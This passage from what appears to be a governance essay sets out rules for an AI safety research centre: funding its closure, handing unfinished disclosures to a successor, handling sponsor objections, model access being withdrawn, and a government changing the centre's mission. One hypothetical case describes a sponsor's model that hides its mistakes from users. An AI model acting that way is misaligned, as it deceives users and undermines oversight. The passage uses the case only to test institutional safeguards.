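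| Confidential material | Return or destruction, except for a sealed copy of the evidence behind published findings | An outside lawyer |
| Unfinished disclosures | The original deadlines and the right to publish | Another research centre, named in advance |

Suppose a centre employs ten postdocs and supports eight doctoral students. Six months' pay for the postdocs would cost about $500,000, including benefits. If the students needed two more years on average, supporting them at roughly $80,000 a year each would cost another $1.28 million. The total, nearly $1.8 million, should be kept separate from the ordinary reserve in its own account, because a director who is trying to save the centre will be tempted to spend everything she can.

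Unfinished disclosures are easy to forget when a centre closes. The centre might close 40 days into the 90-day period between reporting a fault to a developer and publishing it. If nobody inherits the right to publish, the developer can keep the fault secret just by waiting. The contract should let the centre pass the evidence to a successor, which would accept the same duties of confidentiality. The developer would agree to the successor when it signed the contract, so it couldn't reject one later to suppress a finding.

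The university and the director should each publish their reasons for the closure, so that other universities can learn from it.

### If a sponsor objects to a paper

Founders can test their rules against a hypothetical case before they sign anything. Suppose a university centre has four company sponsors and a government grant that covers 30 per cent of its costs. The centre finds that one sponsor's model hides its mistakes from users. The sponsor replies that the test was unfair and asks the centre to wait for the next version.

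The rule should let a sponsor point out errors and request specific deletions, but not change the publication date. If the sponsor complains about a test, scientists it did not choose should check the complaint. If the complaint is right, the centre should correct the paper or even withdraw it. A correction or withdrawal would not mean that the rule had failed.

The rule has failed if the date passes without a paper and neither the reviewers nor the outside panel asked for a delay. It has also failed if the conclusion softens between the first and last drafts without new analysis. The centre should keep dated drafts so that the evaluator can compare them. She should also look at the following year's projects, because the centre might publish this paper and then quietly stop studying the sponsor.

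### If a company withdraws model access

Two months after the paper appears, the company ends the centre's access to its unreleased models and says its strategy has changed. The centre probably can't prove otherwise, so the notice rule should not depend on the company's motive. The company should give the year's notice set out in the access agreement unless it has a security reason not to. The centre should announce that the access is ending and use the notice period to finish its studies.

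The rule would have failed if the company cut off access immediately without a written reason, or if the centre stayed silent in the hope of getting its access back. The hardest failure to spot is a deal in which the company restores access and the centre drops a project, so the evaluator should look for projects that ended at about the time access returned. Outsiders can also check whether the company withdrew from other centres. If it cut off only the centre that had criticised it, a change of strategy is a less believable explanation.

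### If a new government changes the mission

A newly elected government might want the centre to help domestic companies compete instead of studying dangerous behaviour in AI. It is entitled to change what it pays for, but it should not be able to redirect the 70 per cent of the centre's money that comes from other sources. Existing grants should run to their end on their original terms. Changing the centre's stated purpose should require approval by two thirds of its board and a public explanation, and the centre should be free to refuse new money that comes with a different mission. A government's own institute can't have this protection, as changes to the UK's institute showed in 2025.

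An outsider could check whether the rule held by comparing the centre's list of projects before the election with the list a year later. If safety studies funded by other sponsors had stopped without a board vote, the government would have taken over the whole centre while paying less than a third of its cost. Changes that safety researchers welcome need the same scrutiny. The newer plans that New York's governor announced for Binghamton's centre were closer to safety research, but a later governor might be able to reverse them.
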